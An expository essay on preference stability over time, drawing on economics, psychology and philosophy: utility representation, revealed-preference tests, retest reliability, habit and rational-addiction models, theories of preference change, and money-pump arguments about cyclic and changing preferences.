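# Preference stability over time and what it shows about models of agents

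## What preferences, persistence and noise are

Preference stability is the degree to which an agent's preferences stay the same over time. Economists care about it because they use past choices to predict later ones. For example, predicting what a household will buy next year from what it bought this year relies on the assumption that its tastes will last. Psychologists ask whether a preference such as a taste for risk is a lasting trait, like intelligence, or a passing state, like a mood. Philosophers ask what a preference is and whether a rational agent has to keep the ones it has.

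People often make the same choice again after a delay, and give the same answer to the same question months later. A lasting preference would explain this, but so would other things, such as habit or a menu that never changes. To tell these explanations apart, we need to define separately some concepts that people don't distinguish in everyday speech.

### Rankings and utility functions

A preference is an agent's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective and comparative. "Ann prefers tea to coffee" is a claim about Ann, and it does not imply that she likes either drink much. Formal treatments define strict preference and indifference using one relation, "at least as good as". Ann strictly prefers tea to coffee if she finds tea at least as good as coffee but does not find coffee at least as good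 as tea. If she finds each at least as good as the other, she is indifferent between them.

Theorists usually impose two conditions on this relation. Completeness requires that, for any two options, Ann either prefers one or finds them equally good. Transitivity requires that if she finds tea at least as good as coffee, and coffee at least as good as cocoa, she also finds tea at least as good as cocoa. Real people violate both. Someone may be unable to say whether she would rather lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is different from thinking the two losses equally bad. Transitivity fails when a drinker compares a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. She can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so she is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers the first cup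 to the last.

When an agent meets both conditions, a utility function can represent her ranking by assigning each option a number, with preferred options getting higher numbers. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Theory of Choice* contains the standard theorem that, for a finite set of options, a utility function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. In the proof, each option's number is how many options, including itself, it is at least as good as. If Ann ranks tea above coffee and coffee above cocoa, then tea scores 3, coffee 2 and cocoa 1. If she instead prefers cocoa to tea but keeps her other two preferences, each drink is at least as good as itself and one other, so all three score 2 and the numbers no longer reflect her preferences. No other numbers would work, since tea would need a higher number than coffee, coffee than cocoa, and cocoa than tea.

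Only the order of the numbers carries information. The values 900, 10 and −4 represent Ann's original ranking as well as 3, 2 and 1 do, so they don't show how much more she likes tea. The theorem also concerns only the ranking an agent has at a given moment, so it holds even for someone whose ranking changes every day. Treating a utility function as stable over time adds an empirical assumption.

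### Choices and answers as evidence

Researchers can't observe a person's preference ranking directly, so they infer it from what people choose (revealed preferences) or what they report (stated preferences). In *Risk Preference*, Mata, Frey and colleagues (2018) describe how the two traditions measure what is supposedly the same trait, a person's appetite for risk. In revealed-preference studies, participants choose between lotteries for money. In stated-preference studies, they rate themselves from "not at all willing to take risks" to "very willing to take risks", or estimate how likely they would be to go white-water rafting at high water. Some critics dismiss these self-reports as cheap talk, while others object that people's choices in one behavioural task poorly predict their choices in another.

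Inferring a preference from a choice requires assumptions. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, gives the example of a shopper in a large wine shop. The bottle she buys is almost certainly not her favourite in the shop, because she has not looked at them all. She may also be indifferent between several bottles and just pick one. If an observer allows that she could be indifferent between all the options, no series of choices can contradict the theory that she chooses what she most prefers, because any bottle would count as among the best. Ruling out indifference makes the theory testable, but it means calling someone irrational for taking a red-handled screwdriver one day and a blue-handled one the next. Dean therefore treats the link from choice to preference as an implication of a model that might be wrong, not as true by definition.

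A change in choice can also wrongly suggest a change in preference. In another case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket, but she would have taken it if there had also been an orange. Her taste for apples is the same in both situations.

People also disagree about what preferences are, and the answer affects whether preferences can explain anything. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, without reference to mental states. On that view, a preference cannot explain why a choice recurs, because the recurrence is part of the pattern that the word "preference" describes. Mentalists hold that preferences are mental states, which can cause choices. Some of them deny that machines, plants and institutions have such states, even where their behaviour looks like choice by a ranking. Functionalists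 take a middle position, holding that preferences are real insofar as the best theories of behaviour need them to explain and predict it. Asking whether a lasting preference lies behind repeated choices makes most sense on the mentalist or functionalist view.

### Senses of stability

Suppose Ben, Carla and Dev rate their willingness to take risks at 2, 5 and 8 out of 10, and each accepts a certain gamble only if their score is 5 or more. Ten years later they score 1, 4 and 7. All three have kept their rank, but each one's level has dropped by a point. Ben still refuses the gamble and Dev still accepts it, but Carla now refuses it. Whether their preferences are stable depends on whether "stable" means repeating the same choice, keeping one's rank among other people, or keeping the same level.

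Psychologists usually call a trait stable when people keep their rank relative to one another. Mata and colleagues give the example of intelligence, in which people keep their rank for decades even though lost sleep lowers performance and reasoning declines with age. Neoclassical economics makes the stronger assumption that preferences are perfectly stable. Schildberg-Hörisch (2018), in *Are Risk Preferences Stable?*, concludes that individual risk preferences are persistent and moderately stable, but not stable enough to fit that assumption. She proposes treating a person's risk preference as a distribution whose mean is fairly stable over time, with systematic variation around it from causes such as stress or an economic crisis.

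Group averages are a poor guide to how stable individuals' preferences are. If Ben and Dev swapped scores, the average would stay at 5. In *Intertemporal stability of survey-based measures of risk and time preferences*, Drichoutis and Vassilopoulos (2018) surveyed a panel three times between 2013 and 2015 and found a milder version of this. All six of their measures were remarkably stable in the aggregate, but individuals showed significant instability.

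Each sense needs its own statistic. Breit, Scherrer and Preckel (2022) list seven for temporal stability in intelligence research. For example, Cohen's *d* measures how far the average has moved, and Cohen's kappa measures how often people land in the same category again, beyond what chance would give. Research on preferences usually uses the retest correlation, which is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. It is exactly 1 for Ben, Carla and Dev, although every score fell, because a correlation is unaffected by a shift that everyone shares. *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control* therefore measures how far people's raw first scores were from their later ones instead.

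Scores also contain noise, which is variation unrelated from one occasion to the next, such as a misread question or a careless click. A person's score is X = T + E, where T is her actual standing and E is noise. Reliability is the share of the variance in X that is not measurement error, here the share that comes from T. If T has a variance of 6 across people and E a variance of 4, reliability is 6/10, or 0.6. If nobody's T changes between two tests and the noise is equally large both times, the retest correlation is also 0.6, because only T links the two scores. If T drifts so that its values on the two occasions correlate at 0.8, while its spread stays the same, the retest correlation drops to 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48.

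A researcher who sees only the 0.48 cannot tell whether people changed or the test was noisier than she thought. Alwin (1989) therefore defines reliability "net of true change" in *Problems in the estimation and interpretation of the reliability of survey data*. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni and colleagues (2025) estimate three separate quantities for measures of risk preference: reliability, the proportion of variance that is subject to change, and the rate of that change.

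A retest correlation can be low even when tastes have not changed. In a group whose members hardly differ, with a variance of 1 in T and the same 4 in E, the reliability of the same test falls to 0.2, and unchanged tastes would give a retest correlation of 0.2 as well.

### Persistence and coherence

A retest compares an agent's preferences on one occasion with those on another. Coherence is whether the preferences an agent has on a single occasion fit together. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea has incoherent preferences. An agent's preferences can be stable or coherent without being both. For example, four people might each choose once a day from every pair of the three drinks.

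| How the person chooses | Persistent? | Coherent? | Chance of repeating a given choice the next day | Days with a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows one ranking every day | Yes | Yes | 100% | None |
| Follows the same cycle every day | Yes | No | 100% | All |
| Draws one of the six possible rankings at random each morning | No | Yes | 50% | None |
| Tosses a coin for each pair | No | No | 50% | 25% |

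The 25 per cent arises because three coin tosses have eight equally likely outcomes, two of which are cycles.

Sensible-looking comparisons can produce a person with a fixed cycle of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example by Schumm about three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. The buyer finds the red ball in box 1 more attractive than the one in box 2, and the other colours equally attractive, so she prefers box 1 to box 2. She prefers box 2 to box 3 because of the green ball alone, and box 3 to box 1 because of the blue ball alone. None of this is random, and if she compares the boxes in the same way next Christmas, she will arrive at the same three preferences. Her choices then have a structured cause, meaning a lasting feature of the agent that makes choices on different occasions depend on each other, but no utility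 function represents them. It is a separate dispute whether she is irrational, perhaps because a dealer could run a money pump on her (a series of trades, each acceptable to her, that leaves her worse off for certain).

The person who draws a new ranking every morning never shows a cycle if she is offered all three pairs on one day. If she is offered one pair a day for three days, she shows a cycle a quarter of the time, as the coin tosser does. Dean's smallest example of choices that no ranking can explain is a cycle of this kind, with one option chosen over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first. If the three choices were made on different days, an observer cannot tell a cyclic preference from a coherent one that changed between choices, so any test of coherence that collects choices over time is partly a test of persistence.

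### Why a choice might repeat

Suppose Ann chooses tea over coffee in the office canteen on two Mondays a month apart. She may have a lasting utility function that ranks tea above coffee. She may have a habit, so that having taken tea before makes her more likely to take it now (economists call this state dependence). The canteen may not have changed. If the coffee machine has been broken since spring, even people who prefer coffee will drink tea. The repetition may also be an artefact of the menu, for example if Ann always takes the first drink listed. Finally, it may be chance. Someone who tosses a coin between two drinks repeats her earlier choice half the time, so a single repetition is weak evidence for any of these explanations.

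To tell which of these explanations applies in a given case, we need an observation for which they predict different results. Seeing the same choice repeated under the same conditions won't help, because a lasting taste, a habit, a broken machine and a fixed menu all predict it, so the conditions have to change. If the canteen swaps the order of the menu, a person who picks the first item will switch to coffee. If it repairs the machine, a person who wanted coffee but couldn't get it will switch too. Beliefs count as part of the environment here. Someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because she thinks it prevents cavities may stop when she no longer believes this, even though she dislikes cavities as much as before.

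In surveys and experiments, the artefact can be memory. Participants in *Time-Preference Tests Fail to Predict Behavior Related to Self-control* took tests of how they weigh earlier against later rewards, then retook them immediately and again after a month. One type of test gave more consistent results than the others on the immediate retest, but the experimenters suspected that its response strategy was just easier to remember and reuse. A remembered answer also repeats its original error, which breaks the assumption that noise on the two occasions is unrelated and raises the retest correlation.

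Habit is the hardest to separate from taste, since people mostly form habits by choosing what they already like. It would help if the canteen ran out of tea for a month, so that Ann had to drink coffee. Once tea is back, she should return to it at once if her taste is fixed, but stay with coffee for a while if habit is strong enough. Even a prompt return would not establish that she has a utility function, because someone whose fixed preferences form a cycle would go back to tea just as promptly. Establishing that would require offering her cocoa as well, and checking on the same day that her choices from all three pairs fit a single ranking.

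## How utility models explain persistence

### One utility function for several dates

An experimenter can offer Ann all three pairs of drinks in one afternoon. But economists who study households usually have only records of what people bought in different months at different prices, and they look for one ranking that fits the whole record. Samuelson's 1938 proposal led to a simple condition for such a ranking, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone who chooses X when Y is available must never choose Y and reject X on another occasion when both are available.

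Suppose a household buys only coffee and tea, and that it always likes having more of either.

| | Price of coffee | Price of tea | Packets bought (coffee, tea) | Cost | Cost of the other month's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | £2 | £1 | (4, 1) | £9 | £6 |
| June | £1 | £2 | (1, 4) | £9 | £6 |

In each month the household could have bought the other basket and kept £3, but it didn't. No single utility function u fits both purchases, because each basket would need a higher utility than the other. In January the household could have afforded (1, 7), which also costs £9, so u(4, 1) ≥ u(1, 7) > u(1, 4). In June it could have afforded (7, 1), so u(1, 4) ≥ u(7, 1) > u(4, 1).

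Sydney Afriat extended this reasoning to any number of goods and dates in 1967. His theorem covers a finite record in which, at each date t, a household faces prices p_t and buys the basket q_t. One increasing utility function can account for every purchase if and only if there are numbers u_t and λ_t for each date, with every λ_t positive, such that for every pair of dates s and t:

u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (cost of q_s at date t − cost of q_t at date t)

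Here u_t is the utility of the basket bought at date t, and λ_t is the utility one more pound would have brought at that date. If the basket from date s would have cost £3 less at date t, its utility must be lower than u_t by at least 3λ_t, since otherwise the household would have bought it and spent the £3 on something else. For the coffee and tea record, the inequalities are u_June − u_January ≤ −3λ_January and u_January − u_June ≤ −3λ_June. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −3(λ_January + λ_June), which is impossible because both λs are positive.

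Hal Varian (1982) used an equivalent condition that a computer can check directly, the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference. It rules out any chain of baskets in which the household could have afforded each basket when it bought the one before, and the first basket cost less than the last when the household bought the last. With only two goods, comparing pairs of dates is enough.

A single purchase can never fail a test of utility maximization, because some increasing utility function will always make it the best affordable basket. A failure requires purchases from at least two budgets, and in household records these come from different dates. Pooling the dates therefore assumes that one utility function held throughout. In *Prices versus preferences*, Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015) restrict the classical methods to cases where preferences are stable.

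Passing the consistency test is often weak evidence that preferences were stable. Jacobs (2016) reports in *Accounting for Changing Tastes* that studies of household spending over time rarely found violations, while laboratory experiments found many. One reason is that incomes in the household data mostly rose. If a household can afford more every year, it may not have been able to afford its later baskets in earlier years. In that case it never rejected them, so its choices cannot contradict each other, however much its tastes have changed.

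Another difficulty is that records may be incomplete, as when a survey covers food but not rent. Deb, Kitamura and colleagues (2018) deal with this by defining revealed preference over prices instead of baskets. They show that this relation has no cycles exactly when the consumer trades off the utility of what she buys against the disutility of spending. Their method requires less data, but it still tests whether one set of preferences can explain purchases made at different times.

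### Changed tastes or mistakes

The coffee and tea household may have stopped liking coffee between January and June, or it may have made a mistake in one of the two months. Jacobs points out that a badly specified model could also explain the difference.

The size of the failure at least shows how much each explanation has to account for. If the household's tastes were fixed, it found one of the two baskets at least as good as the other. In the month it bought the other, it spent £9 when £6 would have bought one at least as good. So an explanation based on error alone has to account for the household wasting a third of its budget.

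Adams and colleagues measure changes in taste, the alternative explanation. In their model, utility at date t is v(q) + α_t q₁, where v is a base utility function that never changes, q₁ is the quantity of one good, and α_t is the shift in the consumer's taste for that good. Dividing α_t by λ_t, the marginal utility of money, converts the shift into money. A consumer whose taste for coffee has fallen buys as if her tastes were unchanged but coffee cost more than its actual price. They call this higher price the virtual price.

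In the example, let January's tastes be the base and let π be the virtual price of coffee in June. At that price the June basket costs π + 8 and the January basket costs 4π + 2. The contradiction disappears if the January basket costs more, which happens when π is above £2. The actual price was £1, so the household's willingness to pay for coffee must have fallen by more than £1 a packet. But a rise of more than £1 a packet in its willingness to pay for tea would also remove the contradiction, and we can't tell from the two purchases which happened.

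Adams and colleagues prove a more general result. If the quantity of one good differs at every date, then changes in the taste for that good alone can explain any record of prices and purchases. No such record can therefore refute the claim that tastes changed. They respond by looking for the smallest changes in taste that explain the record, which are the values of α_t that satisfy the extended Afriat inequalities with the smallest sum of squares.

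Adams and colleagues applied the method to British tobacco spending between 1980 and 2000, when tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods and far more people came to believe that smoking causes heart disease. They used data from every second year of a household expenditure survey, partly to give habits time to weaken between observations. They studied people aged 25 to 35 in 1980, divided by whether they had stayed in school past the legal minimum age. Within each group, they followed light, moderate and heavy smokers.

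Price rises alone could not explain the spending of any of the six groups. Among light and moderate smokers, the tastes of the more educated had shifted significantly further away from tobacco than those of the less educated. Among heavy smokers, education made no significant difference, and in several periods the spending of the less educated could be explained without a significant change in taste since 1980. When the analysis included drinking, heavy smokers who also drank heavily had hardly changed their willingness to pay for tobacco in twenty years, whatever their education.

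This is some evidence of a lasting taste, but only at a given position in the distribution of tobacco spending. The survey interviewed different households each year, so Adams and colleagues treated the household at the 75th percentile in 1980 and the one at the 75th percentile in 2000 as the same smoker. They assumed that changing tastes never reorder people within an education group, and the data would not have shown it if heavy and moderate smokers had swapped places. The estimates also give only the minimum change in taste needed to explain the spending. An estimate near zero means that a fixed taste could have produced the spending, but tastes may have changed more than that.

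### Fixed tastes and consumption capital

Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, argued that economists should never explain behaviour by changes in taste. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which "will be there next year, too, and are the same to all men". When behaviour changes or differs between people, they argued, economists should keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes.

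This is plausible only if "prices" includes more than market prices. In Stigler and Becker's theory, a household combines the goods it buys with its own time and skill to produce what they call commodities, such as music appreciation. Its utility function ranks these commodities rather than the goods themselves. Nobody sells the commodities, but each has a shadow price, which is the value of the goods and time the household needs to produce one more unit.

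Stigler and Becker's main example is music. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker write a listener's utility as U(M, Z), where M is music appreciation and Z is everything else, and this function never changes. The listener produces M from the time she spends listening and from her "music capital", a stock of skill that grows with her past music appreciation and her education.

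Suppose an hour of her time is worth £12. As a novice she gets 2 units of appreciation from an hour of listening, at £6 a unit. Years later she gets 6 units from an hour, at £2 a unit, so she consumes more of it, as she would of anything that had become cheaper. In the full model the price for a young listener is lower than £6, because listening now also builds skill that will save her time later.

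Whether she spends more hours listening depends on how strongly she responds to price. If she chose 10 units at £6, she listened for 5 hours. At £2, she will listen for longer only if she wants more than 30 units. The theory implies that time spent on music is more likely to grow with exposure when demand for appreciation is elastic, meaning sensitive to price.

Heroin works the other way, because each use makes later euphoria harder to produce. If a dose gives 10 units of euphoria at first and 5 later on, a user who cuts her euphoria from 10 units to 8 needs 1.6 doses instead of 1. Her use grows only if her demand for euphoria is inelastic. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, reversing the usual view that addiction makes demand inelastic. They also predict that a tax will reduce the use of harmfully addictive goods only slightly, but sharply reduce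 the use of beneficially addictive ones.

The theory also extends to habits. Suppose a shopper can search for the cheapest seller before each purchase or return to the last one she found. Each search takes time worth C to her, the good costs p after a fresh search, and the price she pays rises by a fraction δ with each purchase until she searches again. Her total cost is lowest when she makes about √(2C/(δp)) purchases between searches. If a search takes time worth £5, the good costs £10 and the price rises by 1 per cent a purchase, that is √(10/0.1), or 10 purchases. An observer would see her go to the same shop ten times in a row, although she has no liking for it.

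The same reasoning explains why older people change less than young people when the world changes. Their skills suit the old conditions, and they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new skills. Young and old could have identical tastes even if older people seem more attached to tradition.

Stigler and Becker concede that stable behaviour in a stable environment does not favour their theory, since a theory of custom predicts it too. They add that stable behaviour while prices and incomes are changing might count against their theory. But their account of habit covers that case, because a shopper who ignores a price change may be avoiding the cost of a search. Unless someone measures that cost, the theory fits her behaviour whether she reacts or not.

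### Habit as a stock

Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy gave the idea a more exact form in *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (1988). In their model, a smoker's utility at any moment depends on her current smoking c, on her other consumption, and on a stock S that sums up her past smoking. Leaving out an extra term for money spent on reducing the stock, and counting in months, the stock follows the equation

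S_{t+1} = (1 − δ)S_t + c_t

where δ is the share of the stock that wears off each month. A larger stock harms her, but it also makes the next cigarette more valuable. She knows both facts and plans for them. The good is addictive for her if more smoking in the past leads her to smoke more now, even after she has allowed for the future harm.

If δ is 0.2 and she smokes 20 packs a month, her stock settles at 100, because the 20 packs she adds each month then equal the 20 units that wear off. Suppose her best plan is to smoke 20 packs a month whenever the stock is above 50 and none when it is below. A woman who starts at 60 goes to 68, then to about 74, and eventually approaches 100. Another who starts at 40 goes to 32, then to about 26, and eventually approaches zero. The two women have the same utility function and differ only in their history, though they will look as if they have firm and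 opposite preferences about smoking.

The stock also determines how long an interruption must last to end her habit. If the first woman's stock is 100 when a hospital stay stops her smoking, it will fall to 51 after three months, and she will start again if she leaves then. If she stays for four months, it will fall to 41, and she will not start again when she leaves.

Becker and Murphy's model differs from a simpler theory of habit, in which people respond to their past consumption without looking ahead. If the government announces a cigarette tax for next year, a smoker in their model cuts down now, because each cigarette adds to the stock of past consumption she will have when the tax arrives. A smoker who never looks ahead doesn't cut down until the price goes up. Economists have looked for such early responses in purchase records.

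In this model, what persists is partly a fixed function and partly a stock that the agent's choices build up. In the ordinary sense, the smoker's preference between a cigarette and no cigarette changes as her stock grows. It counts as unchanged only because Becker and Murphy hold fixed her ranking of combinations of cigarettes and stock.

### Whether fixed tastes can fit anything

According to Jacobs, Becker and Robert Michael argued in 1973 that an economist who allows preferences to change without a theory of how they form can explain any observation and learns nothing from doing so. Jacobs replies that the same complaint applies to fixed preferences. Anyone who sees behaviour change can look for something else that changed over the same period and add it to the utility function. If she finds nothing, she can suppose that an unobserved factor changed. Jacobs's prime example of such a factor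 is Stigler and Becker's human capital.

If the coffee and tea household's utility function ranks combinations of coffee, tea and month, it can favour coffee in January and tea in June without ever changing. A utility function of this kind can fit any record in which each purchase has its own date, so it rules out no purchases and doesn't predict what the household will buy in July. Some added variables are still reasonable. Jacobs notes that nobody would be surprised if a person's choice between ice cream and winter boots changed from January to July, even if prices and income stayed the same.

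The objection is right about the bare claim that tastes are fixed, and Stigler and Becker partly accept it. They call their hypothesis trivial in one respect, since it amounts to applying standard economics as widely as possible, and they say that nobody can prove it directly. They defend it by arguing that people should choose whichever of the two approaches explains more, and that changes of taste come with "endless degrees of freedom" while prices and incomes must obey known laws, such as the law that people buy less of a thing when its price rises.

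The strength of this defence depends on whether economists can measure the stock. In Becker and Murphy's model, an economist who has a value for the depreciation rate δ can calculate the stock from recorded consumption, and she can't then adjust it to rescue a failed prediction. "Music capital" is much less constrained. If it can take any value that fits the listener's behaviour, it is as flexible as a free change of taste, and Adams and colleagues have shown that a free change of taste for a single good can fit nearly any record. Whether an economist holds taste or the stock fixed, her explanation has content only to the extent that she limits how the other can vary.

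There are also reasons to believe that some preferences really change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites physiological evidence, such as feeding that varies with blood sugar. A defender of fixed tastes could answer by including blood sugar in the utility function. Self-restraint is harder to explain this way. A person who keeps no biscuits in the house expects to want them later and arranges things now to shape what she will want. The encyclopedia argues that we can't easily make sense of this without supposing that what motivates her can really change.

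### Changes in belief, taste and attention

Many changes of preference come from learning something. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, give the example of someone who is indifferent between two lottery tickets until she learns that the left one has won. Her new preference for that ticket derives from one she already had, for winning tickets over losing ones. They call a preference fundamental if it doesn't derive from another. The serious disagreement is over whether fundamental preferences change too.

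*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) examines the view that people maximise expected utility relative to fixed and universal tastes, and that this provides a general framework for explaining behaviour. Expected utility is the average utility of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Bradley compares three models that differ in what they allow to change.

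Suppose Ann can take a trip to Florida. The trip is worth 10 to her in good weather and −20 in a hurricane, and staying at home is worth 0. She puts the chance of a hurricane at 10 per cent, so the expected utility of the trip is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and she wants to go.

| Model | What can change | What happens to Ann | New expected utility of the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical conditioning | Information | She learns for certain that a hurricane is coming | −20 |
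| Jeffrey conditioning | Information and prior beliefs | She comes to think a hurricane is 50 per cent likely | −5 |
| Generalised conditioning | Information, prior beliefs and fundamental desires | She stops enjoying beaches, so good weather is worth only 1 | −1.1 |

In all three cases she now prefers to stay at home, so her choice doesn't show which change took place. Asking her what weather she expects would help, and so would waiting for the forecast to improve. If only her beliefs had changed, she should then want to go again, but if she had lost her taste for beaches, she would stay at home even in good weather. A preference that disappears and comes back can therefore be evidence of a lasting utility function, though a study that only counts repeated choices would record it as instability.

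*A model of non-informational preference change* (Dietrich and List, 2011) describes how preferences can change without new information. Each option is a point in a space with several dimensions, only some of which matter to the agent at a given time. A traveller who thinks only about speed prefers the plane to the train. If emissions start to matter to her as well, she may come to prefer the train, even though she always knew that planes pollute more. In this model, her preference lasts as long as the same dimensions matter to her, so a setting that keeps drawing her attention to speed could make her preference for the plane look like a settled taste.

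The models also differ in how mechanical they take preference change to be. *The kinematics of belief and desire* (Bradley, 2007) treats it as a matter of judgement, of making up one's mind. In the standard picture, new preferences follow automatically from fixed desires and new information.

When one preference changes, an agent may have to give up others to stay consistent. Suppose someone ranks mustard A above B and B above C, then grows tired of A and starts to prefer C to it. She can't keep both of her other preferences, because A over B, B over C and C over A would form a cycle. She might move C to the top and leave A above B, or move A to the bottom and leave B above C, and her new preference for C over A doesn't determine which. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has modelled this kind of revision, and Grüne-Yanoff, in *Preference change and conservatism*, compares Hansson's approach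 with Bradley's. Grüne-Yanoff criticises Bradley's model as unrealistic and argues that it leaves out information in the agent's preferences that bears on how they should change, including which options are similar and which the agent has not ranked.

### A mental cause or a summary of choices

All these models attribute a utility function to the agent, but mentalists and those who define preference by choice disagree about what that means. Thoma (2021) sets out both positions in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. For the mentalist Daniel Hausman, to prefer one option to another is to judge it better, taking everything relevant into account. Dietrich and List argue on functionalist grounds that preferences are mental states because they play the role of desires in everyday explanations of what people do. On the behavioural reading, still common in economics, a utility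 function is a convenient summary of what the agent chooses or would choose.

Strohmaier and Messerli defend mentalism by arguing that merely redescribing choices can't explain them. They add that if attributing preferences to people predicts and explains their behaviour better than anything else, that is a good reason to think people have preferences.

Thoma accepts that everyday explanations refer to mental states, but she denies that these are the preferences in decision theory. People explain a choice by a broad desire, such as wanting to drink coffee. The preferences in a formal model concern far more specific outcomes, such as drinking coffee in the morning, on a day when one isn't running late, with enough left for one's flatmate. She argues that even people who choose deliberately and for good reasons often have no attitudes this detailed. She would therefore treat the model's preferences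 as a description of choices, from which an observer can try to infer the broader attitudes behind them.

The behavioural reading also applies more widely. People choose by habit, on impulse, from duty or after long thought, and a summary of their choices need not specify which. Thoma notes that researchers have applied decision theory fruitfully to rats and pigeons. If a pigeon's pecks at different food prices meet Afriat's condition, the pigeon has a utility function in the same sense that a shopper does, regardless of its mental processes.

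If a utility function summarises choices, then saying that Ann had the same one in January and June means only that a single ranking fits her choices in both months, though it can help predict what she will choose in July. Thoma's version allows an observer to also infer a lasting fondness for tea, but that fondness would be a separate attitude and need not have the structure of a utility function. Only the mentalist reading allows Ann's repeated choices to be evidence that the utility function itself is their structured cause.

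## Whether coherence requires lasting preferences

The models above assume that an agent has a utility function but don't explain why it should have one. A common answer is that an agent without one can lose money and get nothing in return. If this were true of preferences held at different times as well as those held at a single time, rational agents would have a reason to keep their preferences. We could then expect any agent sensible enough to avoid such losses to keep them.

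### Pumping money from a cycle

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) retells a 1955 story about an academic and a corrupt dean. The academic has an offer of a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). He would rather have an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), because it pays much more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) to C, because the post is more prestigious and the pay only a little lower, and he prefers A to B for the same reason. The dean charges him $20 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. The academic now has his original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

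This doesn't yet show that the academic is irrational, because he treated each offer as if it were the last. Suppose he knows from the start that the dean will make only these three offers, and that only the third swap costs money. He would accept the third offer, since he prefers A with $20 less to B. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave him with A and $20 less, and he would rather keep C. So he accepts the first offer, refuses the second and loses nothing.

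Wlodek Rabinowicz's *Money Pump with Foresight* describes a dealer who keeps repeating offers to get around this. But that pump works only on someone who would still expect to choose rationally after choosing irrationally. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, by Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, avoids this assumption by using problems in which the agent's best choice at each step ends the series. In one such pump, the academic has contract A and knows that the dean will make up to three offers.

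| Offer | If he accepts | If he refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | He keeps A, pays $20, and the dean leaves | The dean makes offer 2 |
| 2 | He swaps A for B, and the dean leaves | The dean makes offer 3 |
| 3 | He swaps A for C | He keeps A and pays nothing |

At offer 3 he would take C, since he prefers it to A. Offer 2 is therefore a choice between B and C, and he would take B. Offer 1 is then a choice between ending up with B and paying $20 to end up with A. He prefers A to B by more than $20, so he pays, although he could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson describes a longer series in which an agent of this kind pays over $1,000,000.

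The pump works only if the academic's preferences last from the first offer to the third, and Gustafsson holds them fixed throughout. If the academic instead expected to care less about salary by offer 3, and so to prefer A to C, he would refuse offer 3. Offer 2 would then be a choice between B and A, and offer 1 a choice between A with $20 less and A, so he would refuse both. Gustafsson grants that revising one's preferences does not seem irrational. But he argues that this does not vindicate cyclic preferences, because if the academic has to give them up to avoid paying, the argument against them has succeeded.

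The argument against cycles therefore assumes that preferences persist. It gives the academic a reason to avoid cyclic preferences while he deals with the dean, but not to have the same preferences next year.

### Preferences that change between trades

Another pair of trades seems to show that changing preferences cost an agent money too. An agent starts with B. On Monday it prefers A, so it pays £1 to swap B for A. On Tuesday it prefers B and pays £1 to swap back. It now has B again and is £2 poorer, although its preferences were coherent on each day.

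Whether this is a loss depends on what the agent wanted. If it wanted A for Monday, it got what it wanted. Someone who pays £1 to take a coat out of storage on a cold day and £1 to put it back on a warm one has not wasted £2. The AI Alignment Forum post *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference* gives the similar example of preferring apples during the week and oranges at weekends. That preference can last for years, even though the person's choice of fruit keeps changing.

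The case is harder if the agent cares only about what it will have on Friday. On Monday it wants to end up with A, and on Tuesday with B. On both days it would rather have B than B with £2 less, so on both days it ranks making the two trades below refusing them. Decision theorists call this a dominated strategy, one that is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the general problem as a series of choices that each seem to serve one's concerns well but together serve them badly.

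An agent that knows on Monday what it will want on Tuesday can avoid this loss. If it buys A on Monday, it will pay to return to B on Tuesday and end up with B and £2 less, so it should refuse Monday's offer. The agent that lost £2 either could not foresee its change of preference or did not think ahead.

But foresight doesn't protect the agent from every dealer. Suppose the agent starts with A, and a dealer plans to offer it a free swap for B on Tuesday. On Monday, the dealer offers to stay away if the agent pays him £1.

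| Day | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | A | A with £1 less | B |
| Tuesday | B | A | A with £1 less |

On Monday the agent knows that it would accept the swap on Tuesday and end up with B, so it pays the dealer £1 to stay away and keeps A. On both days it would have preferred to have A and the pound, which it could have had by refusing both offers.

According to Gustafsson, the philosopher Brian Hedden has defended the rationality of agents who fall for money pumps by comparing them to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and end up worse off than if they had cooperated, though neither is irrational. Gustafsson replies that the players end up worse off because their preferences differ, whereas an agent like the academic has the same preferences at every offer and should be able to coordinate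 with himself. This reply doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences change. Its preferences on Monday differ from its preferences on Tuesday, just as the two players' preferences differ, so by Gustafsson's own reasoning its loss need not be a sign of irrationality.

Gustafsson also holds that a series of choices can be irrational only if some choice in it, or some belief or preference behind it, is irrational at the time. The agent's ranking was coherent on each day, and paying the dealer was its best choice on Monday. To call the agent irrational, we would need a separate requirement that preferences last, and the money pump does not establish one.

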